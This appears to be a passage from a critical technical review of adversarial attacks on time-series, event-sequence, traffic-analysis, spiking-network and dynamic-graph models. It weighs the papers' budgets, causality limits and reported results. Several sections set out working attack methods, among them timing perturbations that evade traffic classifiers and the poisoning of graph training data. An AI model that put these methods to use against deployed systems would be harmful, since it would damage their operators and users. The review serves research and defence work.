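| Health | Marks correct (%) | 63.68 | 62.90 | 61.67 | 62.87 | 42.64 |

Chakraborty and colleagues say that PERMTPP did best in 14 of these 16 comparisons, but by their own figures it did so in 13. RTS-P caused a larger time error on Twitter in both settings and on electricity in the black-box setting. PERMTPP won all eight comparisons on marks, where an attack that reorders events ought to have an advantage.

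The effect varies widely between datasets. On Taobao, the black-box attack, which has no access to the target model, lowers mark accuracy from 43.70 per cent to 15.97 per cent, and the white-box attack lowers it to 9.21 per cent. On the other three datasets, the black-box attack lowers accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. On the health data, the white-box attack lowers it by 21 points, compared with 2 for the black-box attack.

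The time errors are harder to interpret. On Taobao, PGD reduced the error from 0.973 to 0.721 in the black-box setting and 0.708 in the white-box setting, so the attacked model forecast times better. MI-FGSM and RTS-D also reduced the error, by different amounts. One likely reason is that these attacks lower the likelihood, which combines times and marks, and PGD did this almost entirely through the marks, cutting their accuracy to below 20 per cent. Khorshidi and colleagues' warning about this error measure applies here. A large lead over PGD in time error is weak evidence because PGD reduced that error.

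It is also unclear which part of PERMTPP accounts for its better results. It differs from the methods it is compared with in choosing an order, in its penalty and in training a network to produce the changes, and the paper reports no run with the permutation switched off. The tables give single values with no spread over repeated runs, so leads as small as 1.350 against 1.309 could be due to variation between runs.

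### Models trained to resist

Chakraborty and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained models, whose training data includes attacked sequences. They trained against PGD, MI-FGSM and RTS-D in turn, on Taobao and the health data. They report that PERMTPP did more damage than the rival attacks in 23 of the 24 comparisons; the exception was one black-box time error.

On Taobao, this training defended well against an attacker without access to the model. Under the black-box attack, mark accuracy was about 41.5 per cent, compared with 15.97 per cent for the ordinary model, and the attack's lead over PGD shrank to less than a percentage point against the model trained on PGD. The white-box attack still cut accuracy to between 18.56 and 21.12 per cent. That is about twice the undefended model's accuracy under the same attack, but less than half the 46 to 47 per cent these models reached without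 an attack.

On the health data, by contrast, training against PGD lowered the model's accuracy under the black-box attack from 61.67 to 49.83 per cent, and slightly lowered it under the white-box attack, to 40.80 per cent. PGD had reduced the original health model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so training on PGD's output taught the model little about harmful changes. On Taobao, the only dataset for which the paper reports training against PERMTPP itself, this defence gave the highest mark accuracy under PERMTPP's attack, but training against RTS-P did about as well on time errors.

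## What could an attacker change in data that arrive live or are already recorded?

The swap in the previous section moved C from 2.3 to 2.2 and B from 2.0 to 2.3. The new times are in order, and a bank's log could contain them. But if the attacker runs a relay that passes events on to the bank and can only delay them, she can't deliver C at 2.2, because it doesn't reach her until 2.3. She could hold B until 2.4 instead, but when B arrives at 2.0 she doesn't know that C will follow eighteen minutes later.

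The causality constraint excludes changes like these. A change may depend only on what the attacker knows when she makes it, and it may never alter what was already recorded. For readings $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ that arrive one at a time, the altered reading is

$$x'_t = x_t + p_t, \qquad p_t = h(x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

where $h$ is the attacker's rule. The rule can also use anything else she knows at time $t$, such as the model's parameters. Once $t$ has passed, $p_t$ stays as it is.

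Most gradient attacks break this constraint because they start from a finished sequence and adjust all of it at once. For example, the attack by Chakraborty and colleagues compares every pair of events, so the shift it applies to an early event can depend on a later one.

An attacker who can't see future events can still set a rule in advance. For example, the relay could hold every B until the next event has gone through, which swaps B and C whenever C arrives next. But she doesn't control how long B is held. If C had never come, the next event would have been the A at 5.0, and B would have reached the bank three hours late.

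### One reading in several windows

Forecasting models make the problem easy to see. Suppose a model predicts the next hour's electricity demand from the last three hourly readings. The reading for hour 10 is then part of three inputs, or windows. Researchers usually attack each window separately, and since each window leads to a different forecast, the gradients for the same reading can disagree. If the true reading is 5.0, the attack might give these results:

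| Window (hours) | Forecast for | Change to hour 10 | Value the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Hour 11 | +0.1 | 5.1 |
| 9–11 | Hour 12 | −0.1 | 4.9 |
| 10–12 | Hour 13 | +0.1 | 5.1 |

Each window on its own looks like an ordinary series with its readings in order. But a tampered meter reports hour 10 only once, so it can't produce all three windows, and neither can a single edit to the database.

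Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, call such attacks physically unrealisable. That is right for an attacker who tampers with the meter, but too strong for one who intercepts every request between the database and the model. The interceptor can supply 5.1, then 4.9, then 5.1 again for the same reading, but anyone who compares two consecutive requests will see the change.

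### One change per timestamp

Su and colleagues require each reading to have a single change, shared by all the windows that contain it. If the reading $v_t$ is entry $l$ of window $n$ and also entry $j$ of window $i$, then

$$\delta_{n,l} = \delta_{i,j} = p_t, \qquad |p_t^d| \le \epsilon\,|v_t^d|$$

where $d$ numbers the variables recorded at each time. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so each value may move by at most 10 per cent of its own size. The reading of 5.0 can become anything from 4.5 to 5.5.

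This leaves the attacker far fewer changes to choose. With 1,000 consecutive windows of 96 readings, a window-by-window attack makes 96,000 separate changes for each variable. A consistent attack makes 1,095, because the windows together cover 1,095 timestamps.

To choose $p_t$, Su and colleagues add up the gradients from all the windows that contain the reading:

$$g_t = \sum_{n\,:\,t \in \text{window } n} \frac{\partial \ell_n}{\partial v_t}$$

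Here $\ell_n$ is the squared error of the forecast made from window $n$. Suppose the three gradients for hour 10 are +0.2, −0.6 and +0.1. Raising the reading would increase the error in two of the windows, but the gradients sum to −0.3, so lowering it increases the total error. The calculation needs one gradient pass per window, about as much work as ordinary PGD.

The full attack, MI-TGAM, repeats this ten times. Each step changes a reading by 1 per cent of its value, in a direction that also depends on earlier steps, and the method limits the total change to 10 per cent. The printed formula multiplies each step by $v_t$ instead of its absolute value. This would move a negative reading in the direction that improves the forecast, although the code may handle the sign correctly.

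The percentage limit also depends on where zero lies. Forecasting benchmarks usually rescale each variable to have a mean of zero. If Su and colleagues did this, an attacker could hardly change an average reading, however large it was in physical units.

The attack was tested on electricity-transformer data (ETT), electricity consumption and road traffic, with four forecasting models of different designs. The table gives the average rise in squared error when the attacker has the model's parameters. All the attacks had to make a single change at each timestamp.

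| Data | Error without attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | MI-TGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 0.408 | +4.6% | +6.4% | +10.9% |
| Electricity | 0.204 | +5.4% | +8.4% | +25.7% |
| Traffic | 0.570 | +1.9% | +3.1% | +9.5% |

On ETT, the average error rose from 0.408 to 0.452, an increase smaller than some of the differences between models. For example, SegRNN's error under attack was 0.416, lower than TimesNet's error of 0.446 without an attack. The large figure for electricity comes partly from iTransformer, whose error rose by 55.6 per cent, while the other three models' errors rose by 15 to 24 per cent. When the attacker had to design the attack on a different model, the average rise was 6.5 per cent on ETT, 8.0 per cent on electricity and 2.1 per cent on traffic.

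### Testing the comparison

The rival attacks change each window separately, so Su and colleagues had to resolve conflicts by picking one of the changes at random for each timestamp. In the example, a random pick gives +0.1 two times out of three, which lowers the total error. Neighbouring readings also get their changes from different windows, so no attack was designed to produce the combined series.

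The result mainly shows that coordinating the windows works better than choosing at random. Another of their experiments, against SegRNN on the ETT data, supports this reading. A single step with summed gradients did almost as much damage as many steps, so the summing seems to matter more than the repetition.

PGD was also at a disadvantage because it starts from a random point within the limit and then takes ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. If it starts at −6 per cent and the best change is +10 per cent, it only gets to +4 per cent. When the gradient keeps the same sign throughout, PGD reaches on average three quarters of the best change. This fits the ETT figures, where PGD raised the error by 4.6 per cent and single-step FGSM by 6.1 per cent. MI-FGSM, at 6.4 per cent, is a fairer comparison, and MI-TGAM's lead over it is 4.5 percentage points.

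Su and colleagues also ran the rival attacks without the consistency requirement, on one model (TimesNet) and one dataset (traffic). PGD then raised the error by 59.57 per cent, FGSM by 85.88 per cent and the strongest attack by 105.25 per cent. MI-TGAM, which stayed consistent, raised it by 15.48 per cent. A window-by-window test would therefore have greatly overstated what MI-TGAM could do through a tampered meter. The 15.48 per cent is not an upper limit, though, because a better consistent attack might raise the error further.

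The remaining problem is that the method uses readings from the future. To choose the change for hour 10, it uses the window for hours 10–12 and compares its forecast with the true demand in hour 13. At hour 10, an attacker at the meter does not yet have the readings for hours 11–13. In the ETT test, both the windows and the forecasts were 96 hours long, so the gradient for one reading used data from up to 191 hours later, almost eight days. Repeating the steps extends this range, because each step also depends on the changes already made to later readings.

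MI-TGAM therefore never gives a reading two values, but nobody could run it live. An attacker could run it on an archive that a model is about to process, because the whole series is already on file. The experiment doesn't quite match that case either. The demand in hour 13 is the correct answer for one window and an input to the next. Su and colleagues altered it only as an input, whereas an attacker who edits the only copy would change it in both roles.

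A live version of the attack could set each $p_t$ when the reading arrives, using forecasts in place of future values. The best live attack can't do more damage than the best attack that uses the actual future values, but Su and colleagues did not measure the difference.

### Attacking readings as they arrive

Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, designed an attack for live data. The attacker has the parameters of a model that forecasts a household's power use one step ahead. She sees only the recent readings held in a fixed-length rolling buffer, and can choose when to alter incoming data. She can't change the model, its training data or the detector that looks for tampering. She alters only a small share of the time steps, under 10 per cent in the experiments.

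To choose these steps, the attack uses a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next reading with a given probability. A quantile model first estimates the lower and upper ends, $q_{lo}$ and $q_{hi}$. The designer then checks past intervals against the readings $Y_i$ that followed and gives each a score:

$$E_i = \max\{q_{lo}(X_i) - Y_i,\; Y_i - q_{hi}(X_i)\}$$

If the interval was 2.0 to 3.0 kilowatts, a true value of 3.4 gives a score of 0.4, and a true value of 2.5 gives −0.5. The method takes a high quantile of these scores as a margin and adds it at both ends of later intervals so that they contain the true value as often as intended.

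INTARG compares the width of the current interval with recent widths. With a target rate of 10 per cent, it attacks when the current width is in the top tenth. This decision uses only past and present data. It then alters the input with FGSM or one of two iterative versions, BIM and NI-FGSM.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues tested it on about two million one-minute readings from one household and on data from 25 houses in Austin, Texas. They compared it with an attack that altered a similar share of steps without looking at the interval. These are the errors with BIM, measured only on the altered steps:

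| Data | Budget | INTARG | Non-selective attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One household | 0.05 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 2.2 |
| One household | 0.15 | 0.310 | 0.287 | 1.1 |
| 25 houses | 0.05 | 0.241 | 0.100 | 2.4 |
| 25 houses | 0.15 | 0.289 | 0.177 | 1.6 |

According to the abstract, the attack increases prediction error by up to 2.42 times. That number is the ratio to the non-selective attack, so it doesn't measure how much worse the forecasts were than with no attack. Calculating this would require the model's ordinary error on the same steps, which the paper does not give.

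The model's error on those steps was probably high even without an attack. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues treat a wide interval as a sign that the model is confident, which reverses the usual meaning and conflicts with their own explanation that intervals widen when demand is volatile. Their rule therefore picks the moments when demand is hardest to predict.

Comparing budgets also suggests that the alterations did not cause most of INTARG's error. On the single household, tripling the budget raised that error by only 11 per cent, while the non-selective attack's error more than doubled. An attacker may still have good reason to strike at peak demand, when a bad forecast costs more, but these figures can't show how much of the error she caused and how much came from choosing a moment that was already hard to forecast.

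It is also unclear how the attack does without the next reading, which the gradient appears to need. For a one-step forecast $\hat{y}$ and a true value $y$,

$$\nabla (\hat{y} - y)^2 = 2(\hat{y} - y)\,\nabla \hat{y}$$

FGSM uses only the sign of the loss gradient. The attacker can calculate $\nabla \hat{y}$ from the model, so she only has to guess whether the forecast will turn out too high or too low. If she guesses wrong, a small change moves the forecast closer to the truth. The paper does not specify what INTARG uses in place of the true value $y$.

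The INTARG paper also does not specify whether an altered reading stays altered. INTARG leaves the input clean at most steps. If "clean" means the original buffer, a reading could change at one step and revert at the next, like the hour-10 reading that went from 5.1 to 4.9. The attack would then need the same kind of access as the interceptor. MI-TGAM needs future readings but clearly keeps one value per reading. INTARG can choose when to attack without future readings, but it may give the same reading different values at different steps.

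### Holding back, adding on and inserting

When the data are events, the attacker's position often determines which operations she can use. The table gives three common rules in exact form, where $t_i$ is the time an event reaches the attacker and $s_i$ is the time she passes it on. The examples use the log A 1.0, B 2.0, C 2.3, A 5.0.

| Rule | Condition | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay only | $s_i \ge t_i$ for every event | Pass B on at 2.2 | Pass C on at 2.2 |
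| Append only | $x' = (x_1, \ldots, x_n, a_1, \ldots, a_k)$ | Add C at 5.5 | Add C at 4.1 |
| Insert only | $x$ is a subsequence of $x'$ | Add C at 4.1 | Remove B |

A network relay can change the timing of packets only by delaying them. *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2020) studies relays in Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. An eavesdropper can't read the encrypted packets but can feed their timing, sizes and directions to a neural network, which identifies the website a user visits or matches the two ends of a connection. The relay attacks this model to protect the user's privacy. It can delay packets, enlarge them or add dummy ones, but it can't drop any without breaking the connection.

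Many models take the gaps between packets as input, and the delay rule is more complicated for gaps. Suppose packets reach the relay at 0, 20 and 50 milliseconds. The relay can shorten the first gap from 20 to 5 milliseconds only by holding the first packet for at least 15. In general, it can shorten a gap by at most the delay it has already given the earlier packet. If the relay doesn't delay the first packet, the running total of its changes to the gaps must therefore never fall below zero.

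Nasr and colleagues deal with foresight by fixing the perturbation before the traffic starts. They train a generator network $G$, which turns a random number $z$ into a list of changes, to do as much damage as possible averaged over $z$ and a collection $D$ of sample connections:

$$\max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z \sum_{x \in D} \ell\big(f(M(x, G(z))),\, f(x)\big)$$

The function $M$ adjusts the result to fit the network's rules, for example by renumbering packets after an insertion. Because the changes don't depend on the connection, they can't depend on its future packets. This restriction is stricter than the causality constraint, which would let the relay react to packets that have already passed.

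But the published formula for timing changes doesn't enforce the delay rule. It limits the mean and standard deviation of the changes in the gaps between packets, and several of the main results use a mean of zero. Some gaps then become shorter, and if too many of the shortened gaps come early, the relay would have to send a packet before receiving it. Delaying the whole connection by a constant amount would solve this without affecting the gaps, but that delay could be large. If 100 independent changes each have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, their total has a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. The changes from a trained generator need not be independent, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

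At that standard deviation, the attack reduced the share of true pairs found by DeepCorr, a model that matches the two ends of a Tor connection, from 88 to 68 per cent, with false matches held at one in a thousand. Random noise of the same size reduced it to 78 per cent, which is about half of the drop. When the optimised changes also had to follow the distribution of natural network delays, the share was 71 per cent.

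The work appeared at a security conference in 2021 as *Defeating DNN-Based Traffic Analysis Systems in Real-Time With Blind Adversarial Perturbations*. In the same year, *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks* similarly criticized earlier methods because they could compute their changes only after the session had ended, too late to protect the user. Its system, Dolos, adds dummy packets while the connection is running.

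Nasr and colleagues report that their blind method beat Mockingbird, an earlier method that uses the whole connection. Anyone who knows the whole connection could also use the blind changes, so Mockingbird was far from the best use of that knowledge.

Some attackers can only append data. A bank customer, for example, can make new purchases but can't edit old ones. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) followed this rule to attack models that predict a customer's age group, whether the customer will leave, or whether they will default on a loan. Each transaction has a category code, an amount and a time. The attacker has a substitute model trained on different customers.

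Some of their attacks break the rule by replacing past transactions, but the versions labelled "Concat" obey it. Concat FGSM adds $k$ random transactions at the end and represents each category as a vector. It then takes a gradient step on the added vectors only and replaces each result with the nearest real category. This replacement avoids the impossible marks that gradient attacks otherwise produce. The attacker can choose the new transactions one at a time, or all together so that each depends on the others.

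Fursov and colleagues report that changing or adding two transactions on average was enough to fool a model at least 80 per cent of the time. But their formula counts an attack as successful whenever the model's answer changes, even if the original answer was wrong. One of the attacked models predicted the right age group for only 56 per cent of customers, so some of the successful attacks on it may have corrected a mistake. The models date from 2021 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones. What an attacker could change depends on the bank's records and is the same for any model.

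Some attackers can only insert items into a sequence. A program that steals a file might make three system calls: open, read and send. Its author can add harmless calls between them, but removing "read" would leave nothing to send, so all the original calls must stay in their original order. Pierazzi and colleagues likewise only added code to malicious apps.

This rule allows more changes than appending does. If we ignore timestamps, an attacker can append two marks from an alphabet of three to the sequence A, B, C, A in 9 ways. Inserting the two marks anywhere can produce 73 different sequences.

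Unlike the relay, the program's author also knows the later calls in advance because he wrote them, so he can choose an early insertion to suit them without breaking the causality constraint. He can no longer do this once the program has run and the system has stored the trace.

Appending or inserting events can push others out of the part of the record that the model reads, even though the record still contains them. If a bank's model uses only the last four events, adding C at 5.5 pushes out the A at 1.0. The website classifiers that Nasr and colleagues attacked read only the first 5,000 packets of a connection. On a longer connection, inserting 500 dummy packets among them pushes 500 real ones past the cut-off. With 500 insertions, one of the classifiers, Deep Fingerprinting, misidentified 91.8 per cent of the connections. Part of this effect may come from the real packets it no longer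 read, although the relay still delivered them all.

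## How is a limit on the total change set and counted?

Access rules determine which changes an attacker can make, but not how many. A relay that can only delay events could hold one of them for a millisecond or all of them for a day, so most attacks also have a budget. When an attack moves events in time, there are three common ways to count the movement. If event $i$ moves by $\delta_i$ steps, earlier or later, the three budgets are

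$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon, \qquad \sum_i |\delta_i| \le B, \qquad \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\} \le k$$

The first caps the largest shift of any event, the second the sum of all shifts, and the third the number of events moved.

| Budget | Example | Permitted with 100 events | Same limit with 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shift | $\epsilon = 1$ | Every event moves 1 step, for a total of 100 | The total can reach 1,000 |
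| Total shift | $B = 20$ | One event moves 20 steps, or 20 events move 1 step each | The average shift falls from 0.2 to 0.02 steps |
| Number moved | $k = 2$ | Two events move anywhere in the sequence | The share moved falls from 2 to 0.2 per cent |

As a sequence gets longer, a fixed limit on the largest shift allows more total movement, while a fixed limit on the total shift or the number of changes allows less change per event. To compare sequences of different lengths, a designer can set the limit on the total or the count in proportion to the number of events.

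### Moving spikes without adding any

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, test all three budgets on data from event cameras. Each pixel in these cameras separately emits a spike when the light on it gets brighter or darker, and the spikes form an event sequence.

The models under attack are spiking neural networks. Their units add up incoming spikes, lose part of the sum at every time step, and fire when the sum reaches a threshold. Suppose a unit keeps half its sum from one step to the next and fires at 1.4. Two spikes of size 1 in adjacent steps bring the sum to 1.5, so the unit fires. If the second spike comes one step later, the sum reaches only 1.25 and the unit does not fire.

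The Spike-Retiming attack moves spikes in time but never creates or deletes any. The software divides each recording into ten time slots. Every pixel has two lines of slots, one for brightening and one for darkening. A spike must stay on its line and within the recording, and each slot can hold at most one spike.

The search keeps a score for every slot that a spike could move to and converts the scores into probabilities. At every step, a strict projection turns these probabilities into a valid recording. It goes through all possible moves from most to least probable, accepting a move if the target slot is free and the budget allows it. Spikes without an accepted move stay where they are. The procedure is greedy, so it doesn't always find the nearest valid recording, but its output is always valid. The network processes this recording, while the gradient comes from a soft version in which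 each spike is spread over several slots.

PERMTPP relied on a penalty instead. To measure what their projection contributes, Yu and colleagues optimised on the soft version alone and projected only at the end. Success at one budget fell from 98.5 to 84.3 per cent.

The spikes on a line are identical, so the count of changes can be ambiguous. Suppose a line has spikes in slots 3 and 4 before the attack and in slots 4 and 5 after it. Either one spike moved two slots or two spikes moved one slot each. The total shift is two slots in both cases, but the largest shift is two slots if one spike moved and one slot if two did.

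### How many moves the attack needs

Yu and colleagues used three standard datasets: DVS-Gesture (hand and arm gestures), CIFAR10-DVS (pictures converted to spikes) and N-MNIST (handwritten digits). The attacker had the model's parameters. These are the success rates on DVS-Gesture, as percentages of the recordings that the network originally classified correctly:

| Network | Total 2,000 | Total 4,000 | Total 8,000 | 1,000 moved | 2,000 moved | 4,000 moved |
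|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 52.6 | 84.7 | 99.6 | 27.7 | 67.9 | 98.5 |
| VGGSNN | 53.3 | 89.8 | 98.5 | 55.8 | 87.2 | 98.9 |
| SpikingResformer | 64.4 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 43.8 | 90.9 | 99.2 |

The abstract reports over 90 per cent success on DVS-Gesture with fewer than 2 per cent of spikes moved. Two per cent is about 3,300 moves, so 4,000 moves, or 2.45 per cent, is over that limit. At 2,000 moves, or 1.2 per cent, only SpikingResformer is above 90 per cent success. The other two networks could well pass 90 per cent before 3,300 moves.

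The same number of moves is a different share of the spikes in each dataset. On CIFAR10-DVS, 4,000 moves are 3.84 per cent of the spikes, and success ranged from 73 to 100 per cent. On N-MNIST, 400 moves fooled all three networks at least 98.5 per cent of the time, but they are 14.2 per cent of the spikes because a digit has so few.

Even when no spike can move more than one slot, the total change can be large. Attacks under this limit had success rates of 92.1 to 98.9 per cent on DVS-Gesture. The percentages above imply about 163,000 spikes per recording. If each can move one slot, the total can approach 163,000 slots, about twenty times the largest total budget in the table.

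One slot is also long compared with the 15-microsecond latency of one of the sensors that Yu and colleagues cite. It is a tenth of the recording, or 200 milliseconds if the recording lasts two seconds. Yu and colleagues consider the attack realistic because event cameras have noisy timestamps, but noise on the scale of 15 microseconds can move a spike into the next slot only if the spike was already at the edge of its own.

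A fixed budget is much less effective when the time slots are finer, so a budget in steps is hard to interpret without the length of a step. With 40 slots instead of ten, the attack success rate against VGGSNN fell from 98.5 to 29.1 per cent for a budget of 8,000 steps in total, and from 98.9 to 13.3 per cent for a budget of 4,000 moves. With 40 slots, each step covers a quarter of the time, and the recording fills more slots, so 4,000 moves are a smaller share of the filled slots.

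The results so far are for binary input, which records only whether a slot contains any events. Yu and colleagues also tested integer input, which records how many events a slot contains. According to their pseudocode, with integer input the attack moves all the events in a slot together and counts this as one move, so a budget of 4,000 moves can shift far more than 4,000 events. Even so, the attack succeeded against VGGSNN only 67.4 per cent of the time at that budget.

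They then trained VGGSNN on retimed recordings. The table shows its accuracy on DVS-Gesture. For ordinary training, the accuracies under attack are derived from the attack success rates.

| Input | Training | No attack (%) | Total 8,000 (%) | 4,000 moved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Ordinary | 95.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Binary | On totals of 8,000 | 48.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Integer | Ordinary | 94.8 | 42.7 | 30.9 |
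| Integer | On totals of 8,000 | 68.8 | 54.5 | 55.6 |

On binary input, the training halved accuracy without an attack and barely improved it under attack. On integer input, it raised accuracy by 12 to 25 points under attack but lowered it by 26 points without one. Few operators would accept that loss unless they expected frequent attacks.

The attack moves spikes both earlier and later in time, tending to delay brightening spikes and advance darkening ones. A live attacker can't deliver a spike before it happens, and the search needs the complete recording, so the results apply to stored recordings.

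Retiming preserves only each pixel's total over the recording, although Yu and colleagues also write that it leaves the statistics of each frame unchanged. Moving a spike from slot 3 to slot 7 lowers the count in slot 3 and raises it in slot 7. A gesture recording has about 16,000 spikes per slot on average, and none of the three budgets prevents an attack from moving 4,000 more into one slot, which would raise an average slot's count by a quarter.

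### Limits tied to natural change

This problem of changes piling up at one moment led researchers on evolving graphs to a different kind of budget. Such a graph is often stored as a series of snapshots. Snapshot $A_t$ is a table with a 1 for every pair of accounts that are linked at time $t$ and a 0 for every other pair. In 2023, Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues, in *Temporal Dynamics-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models*, proposed a limit for each snapshot, which they call TDAP:

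$$\|A'_t - A_t\|_1 \le \epsilon\, \|A_t - A_{t-1}\|_1 \quad \text{for every } t > 1$$

The left side counts the entries the attacker changes in snapshot $t$. The right side is a fraction $\epsilon$ of the number of entries that changed naturally since the previous snapshot. The first snapshot has no predecessor, so it gets a separate limit.

Suppose 100 links change in March, 10 in April and 40 in May. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker may alter 10 links in the March snapshot, 1 in April's and 4 in May's, for a total of 15. If only the total were limited to 15, she could make all 15 changes in April, when only 10 links changed naturally.

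TDAP doesn't fully protect quiet months, though. If the 10 false links in March are missing from the April snapshot, their disappearance also counts as change, so anyone comparing the two altered snapshots could find 21 changes in April instead of 10. TDAP does keep the average change close to its natural value. Apart from the effect of the first snapshot, the average stays between $1 - 2\epsilon$ and $1 + 2\epsilon$ times that value, or between 80 and 120 per cent for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

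The printed theorem gives $|1 - 2\epsilon|$ as the lower limit, which is wrong for $\epsilon$ above 0.5. At $\epsilon = 1$, it implies that an attacker can't slow the graph down. But if the graph alternates between two states, the attacker can freeze it by undoing every second change. The error matters because the experiments used values of $\epsilon$ up to 0.9.

The TD-PGD attack gives every possible link change a score between 0 and 1. Its projection step subtracts the same amount from all the scores in a snapshot and clips the results at 0 and 1, choosing the amount so that the clipped scores add up to the limit. For example, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 and a limit of 1, it subtracts 0.3 and gets 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Random rounding then turns the scores into link changes.

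Sharma and colleagues tested it on models that predict future links from emails in a company, messages in an online community and hyperlinks between Reddit forums. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a pair that will be linked above a pair that won't. TD-PGD beat the other attacks in all but one of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The AUC of one model, EvolveGCN, fell by almost 100 per cent in the worst case, while that of another, DySAT, fell by less than 10 per cent on the online messages.

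Sharma and colleagues tested whether the changes would be noticed by comparing how much the model's internal description of the graph shifts between snapshots with and without the attack. The difference was statistically significant in 40 of 117 cases. For EvolveGCN it became significant once $\epsilon$ reached 0.2 or 0.3, so the attack was noticeable there at the largest budgets. The 77 cases without a significant difference are weak evidence that the attack is hard to detect, because the test compares averages and a detector can look for a single unusual step. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that detectors based on frequencies may catch the attack.

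A per-step limit is practical for live attacks because the attacker can calculate it as soon as a snapshot arrives. Sharma and colleagues tested a live attack, which has to obey the causality constraint. It came close to the offline attack in some of the nine cases but did poorly in two. However, as they describe it, the update adjusts all snapshots up to the current one, which would change past snapshots unless the code freezes them.

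A later paper, Budi and Amagasa's *Exploiting Temporal Importance for Adversarial Attacks on Dynamic Graphs* (2026), drops the per-step limit and returns to a single budget of 5 to 50 link changes over all snapshots. Their method favours early snapshots, on the theory that early changes have more time to spread through the model. But on the Reddit data it made 70 per cent of its changes in late snapshots and 51 per cent in a single one. With a budget of 50, about 25 changes would fall in that one snapshot. They would be hard to notice across a network of 35,000 forums but could stand out if they were concentrated around one forum.

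Giving up the limit did not consistently strengthen the attack either. With 50 changes, the new method lowered EvolveGCN's AUC on the company emails by 60.1 per cent, about 6 points more than TD-PGD did. Against another model on Reddit, it lowered AUC by 3.2 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent for TD-PGD.

### Limits on who and when

The TDAP formula limits how many links change at each step but not which accounts they belong to. *Spear and Shield* (Lee, Lee and Shin, 2024) added limits on which accounts the changes can involve, for graphs in which every interaction has its own timestamp. Its attack, T-SPEAR, inserts false interactions into the data before the model is trained. In the table, $E$ is the set of real interactions, and the example assumes 1,000 of them.

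| Limit | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | At most $p\lvert E\rvert$ false interactions | 300 if $p = 0.3$ |
| Timing | Draw each time from the distribution of real times | If 60 per cent of real messages are from the morning, so are about 180 false ones |
| Endpoints | Use only accounts from the last $W$ interactions | After a–b, c–d and a–e, with $W = 3$: only a, b, c, d and e |
| Concentration | At most $N$ false interactions per account | With $N = 1$, those five accounts can have two, such as a–d and b–c |

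The attack trains a substitute model that estimates how likely each interaction is, then adds the least likely ones that the limits permit. It works in batches to save time. For each batch, Lee and colleagues set $N$ to the smallest number that lets the attack add every planned false interaction. If three false interactions were planned among the five accounts above, $N$ would rise to 2. The fourth limit therefore spreads out the false interactions without reducing their number. An account that is active in many batches can receive more than $N$ of them in total.

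Each model's score depends on how highly it ranks the true interaction among 100 random alternatives. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank, times 100, so a model that always ranks the true interaction first scores 100. With 30 per cent false interactions added, the score of the main model, TGN, fell from 80.5 to 60.0 on Wikipedia edits and from 61.8 to 48.2 on data from online courses. On two other networks it fell by only about 3 points.

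Most of this damage comes from the size of the budget. Averaged over four models and four datasets, T-SPEAR lowered the score by 18.9 per cent, while adding the same number of random interactions lowered it by 14.7 per cent. Another attack did better than T-SPEAR in 5 of the 16 model-dataset combinations in Lee and colleagues' table, although they say that T-SPEAR consistently beat the other attacks.

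Their defence, T-SHIELD, shows how well the four limits hide the attack. During training it drops interactions that the model scores as unlikely and discourages sudden changes in the model's representation of an account. On the Wikipedia data this raised TGN's score under attack from 60.0 to 76.1. The filter gave a false interaction a lower score than a real one 86 per cent of the time on that data, but only 62 to 67 per cent on the course data and one other network. The false interactions had normal timing and involved recently active accounts, but T-SPEAR had picked them for being unlikely, and the filter removes unlikely interactions.

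### Where should the number come from?

TDAP takes the scale of its budget from the data, but the designer still has to choose $\epsilon$, just as Lee and colleagues have to choose $p$. Many budgets are round percentages, such as the 10 per cent of each reading that Su and colleagues allow in their forecasting attack.

For sensor data, measurement noise gives a better-grounded limit. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, took this approach with a neural network at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Crystal collimators are bent crystals that steer stray particles into an absorber, and they work only at a precise angle. Operators find this angle by rotating the crystal while one monitor measures particle losses near the crystal and another measures them at the absorber. The network classifies windows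 of these two signals to show when the crystal is aligned.

Fink and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise. Fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors together, while electronic noise affects each one separately. Their perturbation at time $t$ in channel $c$ is

$$\delta_{t,c} = \sigma_c\,(0.10\,u_t + 0.02\,v_{t,c}), \qquad |u_t| \le 1,\; |v_{t,c}| \le 1$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of that channel within the window. They chose 0.10 and 0.02 after analysing the noise in normal signals and describe them as a conservative upper bound.

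If the two standard deviations are 5 and 50, the shared part can raise the first signal by 0.5 and the second by 5 at the same moment, and the separate parts can change them by another 0.1 and 1. A plain cap of the same overall size would let the first signal rise by 0.6 while the second falls by 6, which beam fluctuations would not cause. When Fink and colleagues tested that cap, the network kept the right answer on 66.9 per cent of windows, compared with 79.4 per cent under the structured budget, so ignoring how the channels move together made the network look less robust.

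The size of a 10 per cent budget depends on what it is a percentage of. For readings around 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, 10 per cent of the reading is about 0.5, or one standard deviation, while 10 per cent of the standard deviation is 0.05.

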